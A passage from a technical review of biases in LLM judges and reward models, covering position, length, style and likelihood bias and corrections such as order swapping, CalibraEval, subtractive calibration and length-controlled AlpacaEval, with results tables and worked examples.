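Position bias has also become less of a problem since then. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed at most 6% of any 2026 LLM judge's verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 37% and 21% for their two judges from 2024. But all eight of their typed decision models had the bias, and *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a severe case on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of these and the first both times in one. It is still worth testing a new judge in both orders at least once.

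### Effects on length and style

Soumik tested these methods for their effect on length and style, using the five judges and the matched pairs from the audit described earlier. The comparison covers four changes to the minimal prompt:

- With reasoning first, the judge must write a step-by-step analysis before its verdict.
- With the rubric, it scores both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, and gives its verdict separately.
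- With swapping, it judges each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, that verdict stands, and if they don't, the result is a tie.
- The combined method puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and runs it in both orders, with the same rule for ties.

Asking for reasons first reduced style bias the most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both judges still strongly preferred markdown, while two human readers scored only +0.13 on a subset of the same pairs. Swapping the order changed style bias by at most 0.06 in either direction, as expected, because the markdown answer keeps its headings in either position.

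The combined method includes reasoning but lost most of the improvement. Style bias stayed about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.73), and fell slightly for Llama 3.3-70B, from 0.40 to 0.35. The rubric may be responsible, because a judge could easily give a neatly formatted answer extra points for clarity, but Soumik doesn't test this.

The results for length were worse:

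| Judge | Minimal prompt | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Eight of the ten changes are toward longer answers. The average score rose from +0.18 with the minimal prompt to +0.30 with reasoning first and +0.33 with the combined method. With only 50 pairs per judge, most of these changes could individually be due to chance, but the table offers little evidence that either method reduces length bias. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell, under the combined method, which also made that judge worse at picking a complete answer over a truncated one (88%, down from 100%). Soumik found no strategy that lowered length bias across all the judges.

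Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may make the longer answer look more thorough. This seems plausible to me only for the rubric, since padding can make an answer seem to have "completeness" and "reasoning depth".

 Reasoning first uses no rubric, though, and the scores rose there as well, so the rubric can't be the whole explanation.

A test on a smaller judge seems to show the opposite. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen 3 4B with its reasoning mode off and on. When another model padded the worse answer, the judge's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Their pairs come from RewardBench tasks with checkable answers, and each has one right answer and one wrong one. Reasoning helps a judge find the mistake, which makes padding less likely to change its verdict. Soumik's expansion pairs contain no mistake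 to find. The two results are compatible if reasoning mainly reduces judgment error without changing the preference between equally good answers.

Jayarao and colleagues found that combining several verdicts without reasoning took three times the computation and raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average over four task categories. Turning on reasoning took 1.8 times the computation and raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

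Sampling may be unnecessary when the developer can see the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares using the most likely score with using the average of all scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With the average, judges also did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, which goes against the advice to ask for reasons first. This may be because a judge puts nearly all its probability on one score after writing reasons for it, so the average differs little from the most likely score.

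A developer also can't rely on the written reasons to reveal a bias. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers attached labels to the answers, such as a date or a claim about who wrote them. On LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, labeling an answer as new rather than old shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. The study did not cover length or formatting, but a judge could plausibly favor an answer for its markdown and explain the choice by calling the answer "clearer" or "more complete".

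### Higher agreement without lower bias

On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, Soumik measured how often each judge matched the human label, with ties as a third option:

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Reasoning first | Rubric | Swapping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
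| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, the largest gain in the table. Its style bias went from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length bias from −0.12 to +0.14. Both shifts are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that the judge became less biased. A developer who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the correction worked.

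Part of Claude's gain probably comes from how it handles ties. It called 98 ties in 400 comparisons with the minimal prompt, and only 50 with the combined method. The human labels include 97 ties, so the minimal prompt produced about the right number, but many of them must have been on the wrong pairs. A judge can get better at telling which pairs are close without any change in its preference for markdown.

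GPT-4o shows the opposite problem. Under the combined method, its agreement barely changed, from 65.0% to 65.7%, but its length bias rose from about zero to +0.28. The agreement score didn't reveal this bias, probably because many MT-Bench pairs have a clear winner and people sometimes prefer the longer answer too. Agreement and bias therefore need separate tests, on separate sets of pairs.

### Why swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar

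Swapping raised agreement for all five judges on MT-Bench, if only slightly for some, and lowered it for all five on LLMBar:

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Reasoning first | Swapping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
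| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Swapping lowers accuracy on LLMBar because disagreements between the two orders count as ties, and a tie is always wrong when every pair has a correct answer. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 15%, and right in only one order on the remaining 25%. If it judged each pair once, in a random order, it would be right on 60% plus half of the remaining 25%, or 72.5%. With swapping, the 25% become ties and its accuracy falls to 60%. The loss is half the share of pairs on which the two orders disagree, so GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points implies that its verdict depended on the order in roughly 22% of pairs.

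On MT-Bench, some of those ties match a human tie. Let t be the share of human ties among the pairs where the two orders disagree. A single verdict is right on (1 − t)/2 of these pairs, and a tie is right on t of them, so swapping helps when t is above one third. Ties make up 24% of MT-Bench labels in the sample, but they are probably more common among close pairs, where a judge's verdict tends to change with the order.

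The loss comes from the tie rule, and a developer can swap the order without using that rule. Wang and colleagues average the scores from both orders, so a judge that strongly favors an answer in one order and slightly disfavors it in the other still picks it. Lukassen and colleagues did the same with the probabilities from their typed decision models. This removed position bias, since each answer appears once in each place, and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. They saw nothing like Soumik's 11-point loss, though their judges and questions were different.

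### CalibraEval, a learned correction for order

Swapping the order requires running every comparison twice. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a correction from a sample of comparisons and applies it to the rest. The correction addresses both position bias and a related preference for one of the labels "A" and "B". It requires access to the judge's probabilities but no human-labelled data.

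For each comparison in the sample, the judge gives the probability of choosing "A" in three versions of the prompt: the original (s₀), one with the two answers in reverse order but with their original labels (s₁), and one with the labels exchanged (s₂). The method then looks for a function g that turns the raw probabilities into corrected ones by minimizing

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

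summed over the sample. The first term is zero when exchanging the labels exchanges the probabilities, and the second when the order makes no difference. The third stops g from settling on 0.5 for everything, which would be perfectly consistent and useless. The function must also preserve order, so a higher raw probability never gets a lower corrected one. If a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.8 when it labels one answer and 0.6 when it labels the other, g might turn these into 0.6 and 0.4. The first answer now wins under either label.

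On RewardBench, CalibraEval raised the consistency of ChatGPT's verdicts across the different versions from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.32, and its accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1%. GPT-4o was already consistent and hardly changed (0.826 to 0.833). Telling the judge to ignore order, labels and length instead made five of the six models less consistent on average across three benchmarks.

Li and colleagues did not test length or style, and their method cannot correct for either because the function g receives only a probability. A judge that gives the longer answer a probability of 0.9 in every version already satisfies the first two terms, and the third term would push that 0.9 closer to 1.

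## Subtracting an estimate of surface quality from the score

Averaging over runs and orders does not remove a judge's preference for polish. Subtractive calibration (Zhou et al., 2024) scores each answer a second time for surface quality and subtracts part of that score from the first. On LLMBar, this made judges better at rejecting wrong answers that look good, but the models used as judges have since been retired, and the test did not measure length or style bias directly.

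The idea comes from contextual calibration, an older correction for language models used as classifiers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes how the developer gives the model an empty input such as "N/A", records which labels it still favors, and corrects later predictions for that preference. *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features* (2024) applies a similar correction to answers by subtracting the log-probability that the model assigns to a reference answer. This subtracts the same amount from every answer to a question, so it can't change which of two answers scores higher. Subtracting Zhou and colleagues' surface score can change the result because that score differs from answer to answer.

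### The formula and its direction

The calibrated score is

calibrated score = N(judge score) − α × N(surface score)

where N rescales each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, and α sets how much to subtract. The paper prints N as

N(x) = (max − x) / (max − min)

This gives the highest raw score the value 0 and the lowest the value 1. If higher raw scores are better, the printed formula reverses every calibrated ranking. It would be correct for losses (negative log-probabilities), where lower is better, so it may be a leftover from the code or simply a misprint. For ordinary scores a developer should use

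N(x) = (x − min) / (max − min)

In this made-up example, the judge's scores run from 2 to 10 over the whole test set, the surface scores run from 4 to 9, and α is 0.5:

| Answer | Judge score | Rescaled | Surface score | Rescaled | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, follows the instruction | 7 | 0.625 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.525 |
| Polished, misses the instruction | 8 | 0.750 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.250 |

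The subtraction turns the polished answer's lead into a loss. With N as printed, the calibrated scores would be −0.025 and 0.250, and the polished answer would still win.

The subtraction can also overturn a correct verdict. Suppose the polished answer does follow the instruction, is the better of the two, and gets a 9 from the judge. Its calibrated score is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375, still below the other answer's 0.525. An answer keeps its lead only if the lead is larger than α times the difference in surface scores, which here is 3.2 points on the judge's original scale.

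The maximum and minimum used to normalize the scores have to come from many answers. If they came from a single pair, the higher score would always become 1 and the lower one 0, and no α below 1 could change a verdict. But taking them from a whole test set makes the correction sensitive to outliers. One terrible answer widens the judge's range and shrinks the differences between its other normalized scores, so the same α has a stronger effect.

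### Estimating the surface with a base model

A base model is trained to predict the next token in a large body of text but not to follow instructions. In this version of the method, the judge's score for an answer is based on the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens given the instruction, not on a written verdict. The surface score is calculated the same way with the base model.

Zhou and colleagues reason that a model learns to follow instructions during fine-tuning, so if the base model gives an answer a high probability and the tuned model gives it a low one, the answer is probably fluent but doesn't follow the instruction. If the instruction asks for a summary in French, for instance, a fluent English summary might be likely under the base model and much less likely under the tuned one.

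This might isolate fluency, but a base model's probabilities also reflect facts. It should assign a higher probability to "Canberra" than to "Toronto" as the capital of Australia, so subtracting that probability removes some of the credit for a correct answer.

The remainder after subtraction may also be partly style. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 examples. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions in the chat model's answers. Tokens outside the base model's top three were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the openings of lists. Subtracting the base model from the tuned one could therefore cancel much of their shared knowledge and keep the assistant's style, which is nearly the opposite of what the subtraction is meant to do.

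The objection isn't decisive, because Lin and colleagues studied the chat model's own answers, and the two models might differ more on an answer that ignores the instruction. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that training a reasoning model may change more than its style.

A preference for length could remain after the subtraction for the same reason. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) finds that alignment training shifts a model toward longer answers, which combine information from several of the base model's answers. If a judge acquires its preference for length in that training, the base model lacks that preference and can't be used to subtract it.

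Summing log-probabilities lowers the surface score as an answer gets longer, so the subtraction takes little off a long answer's score. The judge's own score also falls with length, so the net effect depends on α. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens avoids this problem, and predictable filler then tends to raise the surface score, as it should.

Rare tokens can also dominate the difference in log-probabilities between two models. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains 6.9 on the natural-log scale, while one that rises from 10% to 90% gains only 2.2. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports this problem with raw log-probability differences and weights them to reduce it.

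*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such differences work as scores. The researchers trained six small models in two ways on the same preference data. One kind of reward model had a separate scoring layer, and the other used the tuned model's log-probability minus the original model's, which is Zhou and colleagues' subtraction with α = 1 and no rescaling. The second kind relied more on the particular words in an answer and usually did worse than the first when the answers were paraphrased or translated. It did as well or better on math and code. Zhou and colleagues used an existing model without this extra training, so the weakness may not fully apply to their method.

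### Estimating the surface with a second prompt

When the judge returns only text, Zhou and colleagues prompt it again to score only superficial qualities, then subtract that score from its original score. They wrote three versions of this second prompt. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) recommends the same approach for proprietary judges, with points deducted for excessive verbosity or unwarranted confidence.

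The judge should rate surface quality and overall quality in separate calls. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) had GPT-4 rate four qualities of a summary in one reply. GPT-4's scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human raters. If a judge rates surface and overall quality in one reply, the two scores might likewise be nearly the same, and subtracting one from the other would leave mostly noise.

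Separate calls may not solve the problem completely. A judge that detects a mistake may also give the answer a lower clarity score, which reduces the amount subtracted from the wrong answer's overall score.

### Results on LLMBar

Zhou and colleagues tested base-model subtraction on text-davinci-003, with davinci-002 as the base model, and prompt subtraction on GPT-4-1106-preview. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the first version of the surface prompt for GPT-4:

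| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | Manual | GPTOut | GPTInst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 70.0 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| With base-model subtraction | 71.5 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 57.2 | 68.4 | 67.0 |
| davinci-002 alone | 64.5 | 37.3 | 37.4 | 36.3 | 28.8 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4 | 88.0 | 37.3 | 56.5 | 79.8 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| With prompt subtraction | 83.5 | 45.5 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 69.8 |

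The average weights all five sets equally, including Natural. On the four adversarial sets alone, text-davinci-003 rose from 43.6% to 65.9% and GPT-4 from 59.4% to 66.4%.

The davinci-002 row makes the gain for text-davinci-003 less impressive. The base model picked the right answer in only 35% of adversarial pairs, averaged over the four sets, so always picking the answer it scored lower would have given 65% accuracy, about the same as the calibrated judge. Any rule that penalizes attractive answers does well on adversarial pairs. The Natural set is a better test, because the same rule would have scored 35.5% there and the calibrated judge scored 71.5%. The method did keep the judge's useful information, at least in this version. With a second way of computing text-davinci-003's scores from its probabilities, accuracy on Natural fell from 76.0% to 72.5%.

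GPT-4 lost 4.5 points on Natural with the first surface prompt, and 5 and 6 points with the other two. The set has only 100 pairs, so losses this size could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues take the rise on GPTOut as a sign of reduced self-preference, since GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in that set, but the rise is only two pairs out of 47.

They also conclude that the bias comes mainly from pretraining, because base-model subtraction produced the larger gain. The comparison can't support this, because the two methods ran on different judges and text-davinci-003 had much more room to improve. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies the judge's post-training data as one influence on self-preference, which suggests that pretraining isn't the only source of bias.

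Adding rules to the judging prompt is simpler than prompt subtraction and may work as well. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short list of rules, such as prioritizing whether the output honestly carries out the instruction. Its average accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.8% on the adversarial sets, and from 93.5% to 95.5% on Natural. The 7.7-point gain on the adversarial sets is slightly larger than the 6.9 points from prompt subtraction. The starting points differ a lot, probably because of the prompt or the version of GPT-4, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. A developer should still try the rules first, since they don't require a second call.

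### How much to subtract

Zhou and colleagues also varied α. As it rose from zero, accuracy on the adversarial sets increased. They describe accuracy on Natural as stable, although GPT-4's result in the table is already lower. Once α passed about 0.8, accuracy fell on both the adversarial sets and Natural.

The fall on Natural is expected, because davinci-002 alone was right on 64.5% of those pairs and its preference is therefore useful evidence. That doesn't explain the fall on the adversarial sets, where the more polished answer is usually wrong. At a very large α, the judge's own score stops mattering and the verdict reverses the surface score, which would give text-davinci-003 an accuracy of about 65% on the adversarial sets and 35.5% on Natural. The judge does best at a smaller α, where its own assessment of instruction following still affects the verdict.

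The best α depends on the judge, the surface score, the range used for rescaling and the benchmark's mix of pairs, so 0.8 may not suit other setups. To choose α, a developer needs labeled comparisons like those the judge will evaluate, with some held back to check the choice.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trade-off to people's preference for detail, fluency and formality. The premise is plausible, since the two readers in Soumik's markdown test slightly preferred markdown. But results on LLMBar can't support this explanation, because its labels are based on instruction following, not taste. A drop in accuracy on Natural means that the judge is making more mistakes about instruction following. The curve doesn't show whether the judge has also stopped rewarding qualities that readers enjoy.

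A proper test would use pairs that people have voted on and in which both answers follow the instruction. The developer could then look for the α at which the judge favors polished answers as much as people do. There may be no single value that achieves this, because α removes detail, fluency and tone together, and people may care about one more than another.

The method also assumes that the judge overrates surface quality. If the judge already penalizes padding, as Lukassen and colleagues found for LLM judges from 2026, subtracting a surface score that rises with length would make its scores favor short answers even more.

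### Judges that overrate likely text

Base-model subtraction relies on judges overrating text to which a language model assigns high probability. The usual measure of this probability is perplexity, which is e raised to the negative average log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of experts. The summaries GPT-4 gave a coherence score of 2 had an average perplexity of 8.2, and those it gave a 5 had an average of 5.3. For the experts, the figures were 6.8 and 6.4, so they also preferred more predictable (lower-perplexity) summaries, but only slightly. GPT-4 even tended to give higher scores when the original article was predictable, although that doesn't reflect the quality of the summary.

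Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found the same pattern in pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena (*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2024). Several judges, including Llama 3.1, responded more strongly to differences in perplexity than people did. For most of the models they could check, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, call this likelihood bias and measure it against human scores. For each text they compute two numbers:

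- the likelihood score, which is the log-probability of the text given the input and the task description
- the unfairness score, which is the judge's score minus the human score, after rescaling both to the same mean and range

The bias score is the rank correlation, over a whole dataset, between a text's likelihood and how much the judge overrates it. It is positive when the judge tends to overrate likely texts and underrate unlikely ones, and zero when its errors have no such pattern. A judge that gives random scores would also get about zero, so Ohi and colleagues also report each judge's correlation with human scores.

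Their correction subtracts nothing. They rescale both numbers to run from −1 to 1 with a mean of zero, then rank the training examples by

|likelihood score + unfairness score|

A likely text (0.8) that the judge overrated (0.7) gets 1.5, as does an unlikely text (−0.8) that it underrated (−0.7). A likely text (0.8) that it underrated (−0.7) gets only 0.1. The eight highest-ranked examples go into the judge's prompt with their human scores. The comparison condition uses eight randomly chosen examples, also with human scores, so any difference comes from the choice of examples.

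They tested this on data-to-text, which turns structured facts into English sentences, and on grammar correction. The table gives results over all rating criteria:

| Task | Judge | Bias before | Bias after | Human correlation before | Human correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data-to-text | Llama2-13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
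| Grammar correction | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction | Llama2-13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Bias fell and agreement rose in all four rows, though the changes in grammar correction were not statistically significant. Most of GPT-3.5's bias remained. On fluency in data-to-text, its bias rose from 0.26 to 0.29 while its correlation with human scores rose from 0.41 to 0.55, so a reduction in bias can't explain the better agreement there.

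The bias also depended on what the judge was rating. In data-to-text, GPT-3.5's bias score was 0.43 for relevance and 0.40 for coverage of the data, but only 0.26 for fluency. The lower score for fluency makes sense because high-likelihood text is often more fluent, and people reward it for that too. This suggests refining subtractive calibration by subtracting a fluency estimate from relevance and coverage scores but leaving fluency scores unchanged.

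### Newer judges and access to probabilities

Likelihood plays a smaller role in tests on newer judges, though these tests measure the preference for likely text and do not try the subtraction. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied judges that compare answers in different languages. For the multilingual judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and log-perplexity difference was only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explains roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favored English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same, and subtracting likelihood would not remove that preference.

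Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favor their own answers because they find the text more predictable. For requirements that an answer fails, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark, 1.03 on a medical one and 0.94 on instruction following. Predictability therefore does not fully explain self-preference, at least on coding.

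Pombal and colleagues could run this analysis only on the nine open-weight judges among their 12, which excluded GPT-5 and the two Claude models. Closed models caused the same difficulty in earlier work. Wataoka and colleagues had to omit GPT-4, and Ohi and colleagues used Llama2-13B's probabilities in place of GPT-3.5's. Base-model subtraction in its original form therefore suits open judges whose developers also publish the base model, as with some Gemma and Llama models. For a closed judge, a developer could take the surface score from an unrelated open base model, but that score would reflect how probable the text is under the open model, which may differ from how probable it is under the judge.

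Prompt-based corrections avoid this problem. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares two that need no surface score. One warns the judge about a specific bias beforehand, and the other has the judge criticize its own verdict for bias and then judge again. The paper's formatting test has 500 math items in which the wrong answer has equations and step headings and the right one is plain text. A developer could test subtractive calibration on the same items, and use a second set with the formatting on the correct answers to catch an α that is too high.

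## Removing length and formatting effects by regression

With subtractive calibration, the developer has to choose how much of the surface score to subtract. Regression estimates that amount from the judge's past verdicts. If longer answers have won more often than the strength of the models behind them would predict, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. This method needs no human labels for individual answers, but it assumes that length is unrelated to quality once the other terms are in the regression, which is sometimes false.

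### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested chatbot's answer with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first because people showed a similar preference for longer answers on their data. Then AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, and model builders could raise their rank by making their models wordier.

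Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which can be written as

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ, the chatbot's overall strength relative to the baseline
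- φ × tanh(d / s), the length effect, where d is the chatbot's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the size of the effect
- ψ × γ, the instruction effect, where γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline and ψ is how much this chatbot's results depend on that

The tanh function levels off, so a big difference in length counts for only a little more than a moderate one.

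To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average what remains over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γ)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length effect is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. If we leave out the instruction term, the predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.61) = logistic(0.21), or 55%. Without the length effect, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

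AlpacaEval estimates γ once from all the models together and fits the other terms for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model beats another 30% of the time, the other wins 70%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told each chatbot to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

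| Chatbot | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Corrected | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

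Asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 14.3 points but its corrected score by only 1.6. Claude 2.1's corrected score still rose by 5 points, and the correction slightly widened the absolute gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo's concise and detailed scores. Relative to the size of the scores, the variation fell from about 25% to 10% on average. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model asked to be concise can leave out something useful.

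The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots in early 2024. The increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correlation compares rankings of whole chatbots, so the increase doesn't show that the judge agreed with people on more individual answers.

A length correction can be gamed too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the corrected rate was 25.9%. A penalty that pulls φ toward zero reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

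Ordinary models can have a milder version of this problem. The regression estimates the length effect for a chatbot by comparing its longer answers with its shorter ones. If the chatbot almost never writes an answer as short as the baseline's, its score at equal length is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests that it may have distorted the result for one of the paper's own models, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the corrected win rate of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

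### Correcting reward scores by length

AlpacaEval's regression needs to know which chatbot wrote each answer and which instruction it was answering. A reward model that scores training data usually can't supply both. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, therefore use only the length and the score of each answer. They assume that the score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends on its length, and they estimate the bonus as follows:

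1. Score a large set of answers and record the length of each in characters.
2. For each answer, find the others closest to it in length. In most of the tests this is a third of the set.
3. Fit a straight line of score against length to these neighbors, giving more weight to the closest ones, and read off the expected score at the answer's own length.
4. Refit the line a few times, giving less weight to answers with unusual scores.
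5. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.

Each line covers only a narrow range of lengths, so the lines together can trace a curve. The method can therefore handle a judge that favors moderately long answers but penalizes very long ones, a pattern that AlpacaEval's single length coefficient can't represent.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Answer | Length | Score | Expected score at that length | Corrected score |
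|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 words | 2.8 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Long | 400 words | 4.1 | 4.5 | −0.4 |

Before the correction, the long answer leads by 1.3 points. But it scores slightly below a typical 400-word answer, while the short one scores above a typical 100-word answer, so after the correction the short answer leads by 1.2 points.

The calculation corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one CPU, and a few hundred answers were enough to get most of the benefit.

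Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench. Regression alone raised the average score by 2.93 points, with changes for individual models ranging from a loss of 1.03 points to a gain of 9.01. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 3.11 points, which comes from adding regression to a fixed length penalty. That penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each character and raised the average score by 2.18 points on its own.

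These gains are partly due to the benchmark. The shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench pairs and 90% of Chat Hard pairs, so almost any correction that favors shorter answers will raise the score. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the subtracted amount by a constant, the average gain was highest (3.14 points) with a constant of 1.4. At that setting the reward models would tend to score shorter answers higher, so the extra accuracy came from overcorrecting for length.

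The correlation between length and score is better evidence that the method removes length preference. Its average size across the 33 models fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with regression, but only to 0.21 with the fixed penalty. The penalty doesn't adapt to the judge. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B already had almost no length preference (a correlation of −0.04). Regression left that correlation unchanged, but the penalty pushed it to −0.30. Eurus-RM-7b gives scores in the hundreds, so the penalty had no effect on it.

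Regression should also adapt to a judge that marks padding down, by finding a negative length effect and adding points to the longer answers.

### Agreement with people before and after

Eight of the reward models also ranked the 184 chatbots on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Before regression, all eight were easy to game, because a chatbot's win rate varied by 21% to 38% when its wordiness changed. Regression reduced this variation to between 9% and 12%. Huang and colleagues then compared the rankings with two Chatbot Arena rankings from August 2024, the ordinary one and one that Arena had corrected for length. They ran the same test on AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo judge, converting its probabilities to log-odds and regressing those on the difference in length.

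The rank correlations were:

| Judge | Human votes as cast, before | Human votes as cast, after | Length-corrected votes, before | Length-corrected votes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.917 | 0.965 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 0.906 | 0.951 | 0.869 | 0.961 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.898 | 0.907 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 0.868 | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.868 |
| Average of all eight reward models | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.853 | 0.921 |

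After the regression, agreement with human votes rose clearly only when the votes were also corrected for length. Agreement with the original votes barely changed on average, and it fell for two of the eight reward models. This makes sense if voters also somewhat prefer longer answers, because the regression removes the judge's entire length preference, including the part that voters share.

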